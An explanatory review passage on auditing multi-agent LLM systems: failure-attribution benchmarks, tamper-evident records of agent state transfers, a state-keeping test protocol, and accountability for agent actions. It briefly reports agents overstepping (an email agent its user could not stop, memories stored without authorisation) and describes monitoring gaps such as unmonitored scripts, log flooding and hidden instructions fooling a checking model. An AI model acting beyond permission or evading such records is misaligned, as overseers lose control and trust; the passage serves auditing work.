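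Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three initial methods, published in 2025, found that step in only 14.2% of cases. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reported 52.7%. Its method first works out which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their content came from and what later steps did with it, and chooses among the suspicious steps. In one log, step 12 retrieved a correct table of films, step 16 overlooked a film in it, and step 19 gave the wrong total. DeFA identified step 16, as the annotators had.

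Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better models. When Deng and colleagues ran the three early methods on current models, the methods found between 14.7% and 37.5% of the steps responsible for failures. Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the step. DeFA named the right agent in 72.3% of cases, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar gap between agent and step accuracy for every method it compared.

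DeFA scored 80.3% on 300 logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which seems to be much easier than Who&When. When a model was just shown the whole log and asked for the faulty step, it found 69.7% of them on Who&When Pro, but the same model found only 17.9% on Who&When. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the builders of Who&When Pro inserted an error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the correct answer more certain, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than those agents make on their own. The wrong product code is more like the errors in Who&When.

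An agent can also repeat an error it didn't make. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly named two cities, but the next agent misread one of them, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. BLADE therefore classifies each step by whether it introduced an error, passed one on or repaired it. In the purchasing example, the sub-agent introduced the wrong code and the purchasing agent passed it on. On the four sets of logs where Guo and colleagues tested this, adding these labels raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points compared with using only the dependencies between steps. BLADE found 54.0% of the responsible steps in the part of Who&When with automatically generated agent teams, but only 31.0% in the part with a hand-built team.

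More than one step can correctly be called the cause of a failure, depending on the definition used. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule based on each component's role. If a later component has the job of catching an error and could still do so, the decisive failure is the point where it misses the error. The sub-agent's report is the decisive step under the Who&When definition, but under the role-based rule it could be the harness's check or the manager's approval, depending on whose job it was to check product codes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) records where an error originated separately from the decisive step.

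Human annotators disagree as well. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps they thought had led to a failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one person. When a method chooses a different step from the one labeled correct, another careful reader may therefore still accept its choice.

Incomplete logs make the search harder. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. They also tested their best log-reading method on their own collection of 220 failed runs. It found the responsible step in 30% of cases when the logs were complete, and in 17% when the agents' inputs and the description of the system were missing. Letting it rerun parts of the work raised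 the figure to 33%.

### Recording each transfer of state

In their November 2026 design, Shah and Kathrotia try to avoid this guesswork by recording the links as the agent works. They identify eight ways the harness transfers content between the model's context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world: reading an observation, assembling the context, compacting it, writing to memory, merging memories, acting, rolling back and delegating.

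At each transfer, the harness writes a record to a store that the agent can't change. The record identifies who acted and for whom, the approval involved and how often the agent has used it, and what content went in and came out. It also includes labels for how trustworthy and confidential the content is, and the results of any checks. Each record contains a hash of the one before it. If someone later edits the record of the sub-agent's report, its hash no longer matches the one in the next record, and a verifier can see where the chain breaks.

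Ordinary software performs most of the checks. It can compare hashes, confirm that a sub-agent received no more permissions than its parent had, and match a restored snapshot with the right cache. These checks are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. Checking whether a summary preserved a constraint in different words requires a model, which can make mistakes or follow instructions an attacker has hidden in the text. Shah and Kathrotia therefore store the checking model's prompt and output for an auditor to inspect.

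The design was tested on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and the other half contained planted faults of six kinds, including a dropped constraint, an approval reused after a rollback, and a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions.

| What the harness recorded | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's activity (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
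| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Every transfer, deterministic checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Every transfer, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the links between pieces of content and their sources had the largest effect, reducing the share of faulty steps found from 98.3% to 48.3%. The share fell to 65.0% without the approval and cache records, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite.

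The median time to write a record was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven kinds of transfer and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers take up about half a megabyte. These figures leave out the stored full texts and the model calls, which would account for most of the time and storage.

The 98.3% isn't comparable with DeFA's 52.7%. DeFA has to infer the links from text, and it looks for errors that nobody planted, whereas Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of faults their records were designed to reveal. They acknowledge that the design still needs testing on live systems. Their experiment is good evidence that ordinary logs omit information an auditor needs, but much weaker evidence of how many real mistakes an auditor would trace.

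In the chair example, an investigator could use the transfer records to quickly trace the order back to the report and the quote. The records probably wouldn't have revealed a problem beforehand, because the sub-agent had permission to write its report and nobody altered it afterwards.

### Missing events, dishonest records and privacy

Neither a hash chain nor a succession receipt can reveal an event that nobody recorded. An agent might send an email through a script that the harness doesn't monitor, or an attacker might flood the log. Shah and Kathrotia list both as open problems. They also report that when other researchers replayed existing agent logs through monitoring software, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The software then flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

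Other people's records can reveal some of what is missing from a log. If B has an order that doesn't appear in the company's log, either the log is incomplete or somebody else sent the order.

The company may also be dishonest. Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes that whoever operates the store doesn't rewrite it. A company that wanted to blame the manager could change what the approval screen had shown and recompute every later hash. The Agent Flight Recorder, another system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, can guard against this by publishing a fingerprint of its records on a public ledger, much as Sabey recommends for receipts.

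Reconstructing what happened also takes more work as the number of agents grows. For the METR report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying an incident that involved about 1,200 agents, according to Greenblatt's summary.

Detailed records also create a privacy problem. The trail behind the order includes the manager's messages and perhaps A's confidential discount. Shah and Kathrotia suggest restricting access to the full text and using keyed hashes for identifiers, which no one can reproduce without a secret key. If A asks the company to delete its terms, the company could remove the text and leave the hash. An auditor could still verify the chain but could no longer read what the agent had relied on. Screenshots are harder to handle because a hash can't replace an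 image that the auditor has to see.

People may not even know what there is to delete. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation.

### Testing whether a system keeps the right state

Ding and colleagues propose a test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, that a company can use to check whether its agent keeps the state an audit would need, before anything goes wrong. The tester gives the agent events one at a time, such as a restart, a deletion request, a withdrawn permission or a false instruction from an outsider. The tester then asks neutral questions, rebuilds the agent's state from the answers and evaluates it with fixed rules instead of a model.

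The events have more structure than ordinary notes. For example, each has a "permission epoch", a number that goes up whenever somebody's authority changes. If epoch 4 starts when the manager withdraws the budget, a system that still acts on a permission from epoch 3 fails the test.

The protocol scores duties, such as reporting the current permission or logging a rollback, separately from prohibitions, such as revealing a deleted value. A system that stores nothing will never reveal anything, so a combined score would make it look respectable. These are the results of a pilot with nine fault patterns:

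| System | Duties met (of 15) | Prohibitions respected (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's own rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three systems that store the text of events | 7 each | 40 each |
| Imitation of the memory system Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself, in one local set-up | 3 | 36 |

The last three rows used the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The three text systems found their text in different ways but met the same duties. They could usually tell from the text whether somebody had deleted a value, but they didn't keep track of the current permission epoch or of conflicts between people's instructions. Giving three other small models the full text didn't help, as none met more than seven duties.

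The pilot didn't test whether these systems would do well with the missing fields added. Ding and colleagues say this experiment is necessary before anyone draws stronger conclusions. Without it, the result shows little more than that a system with no place to store permissions can't report them. The reference program's perfect score shows that the duties are achievable in the test, but the program isn't a product a company could deploy. The pilot also didn't measure how long recovery takes or what it costs.

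### Identifying the agent and its owner

Supplier B needs to know whose order it has accepted, and the company's auditor needs to know which agent wrote which entry. One identifier is unlikely to serve both purposes. B only needs an identifier that leads to the company, which the delegation tokens proposed by South and colleagues would provide. The auditor needs more than the name "purchasing agent", because the model acting under that name changed on 10 June. The record should also identify the model version, the session and, if there are several copies, the copy.

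An identifier that links an agent to its owner can expose owners who have done nothing wrong. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national system in China that links each agent to a verified legal person but divides the link between two public agencies, so identifying the owner requires a separate legal order to each. This lets someone harmed by an agent trace its owner without revealing the owner to everyone who deals with the agent. Owners' privacy depends on the agencies staying independent of each other, and the system can't trace unregistered agents.

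Knowing who owns an agent doesn't settle who should be responsible for what it does. The simplest position is that whoever deploys the agent should be. This suits B, which dealt with the company and couldn't inspect its agents. It can be hard on a company that couldn't have foreseen a fault in somebody else's model, though the company may be able to recover its loss from the model's supplier if their contract allows.

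If no particular person is clearly behind an act, B could make a claim against the A-corp, an entity proposed by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib. But if the A-corp had little money, B might win and still not be paid, unless the law required the A-corp to hold insurance or made its owners pay.

A third approach would divide responsibility according to what each person and agent contributed. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in an analysis that Shah and Kathrotia summarise, argue that once people and agents together have enough autonomy and keep reacting to one another, no rule for dividing responsibility can meet four basic requirements of accountability at once. Audits and oversight can't fix this without restricting the autonomy. If the result holds, it is a serious problem for large groups of agents. Even then, the law could make the company pay B and leave the others to argue about their shares afterwards.

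### Responsible without the power to intervene

The records show that the manager approved the chair order. But if the approval screen showed only a product code, a quantity and a total, even a careful manager couldn't have seen that the armrests were missing. The approval therefore doesn't prove that the manager could have prevented the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash.

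Chen and colleagues' rule for decisive failures could make this problem worse if a company applied it to people. The rule is sensible for software because it helps developers find the check that needs fixing. In the case of the chairs, the company could use it to blame the manager for failing to catch an error that the screen didn't show.

Before holding an approver responsible, an auditor should find out what the person saw, how long they had to decide, and whether they could have refused or stopped the action. Summer Yue, for example, could see what her email agent was doing but couldn't stop it from her phone. The harness can record the exact approval screen, the time between request and answer, and how many other requests the person handled that day.

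These records may lead to someone who isn't in the order's history. If the company sends the manager 40 requests an hour that show only product codes, whoever designed that process arguably bears more responsibility than the manager who clicked "approve".
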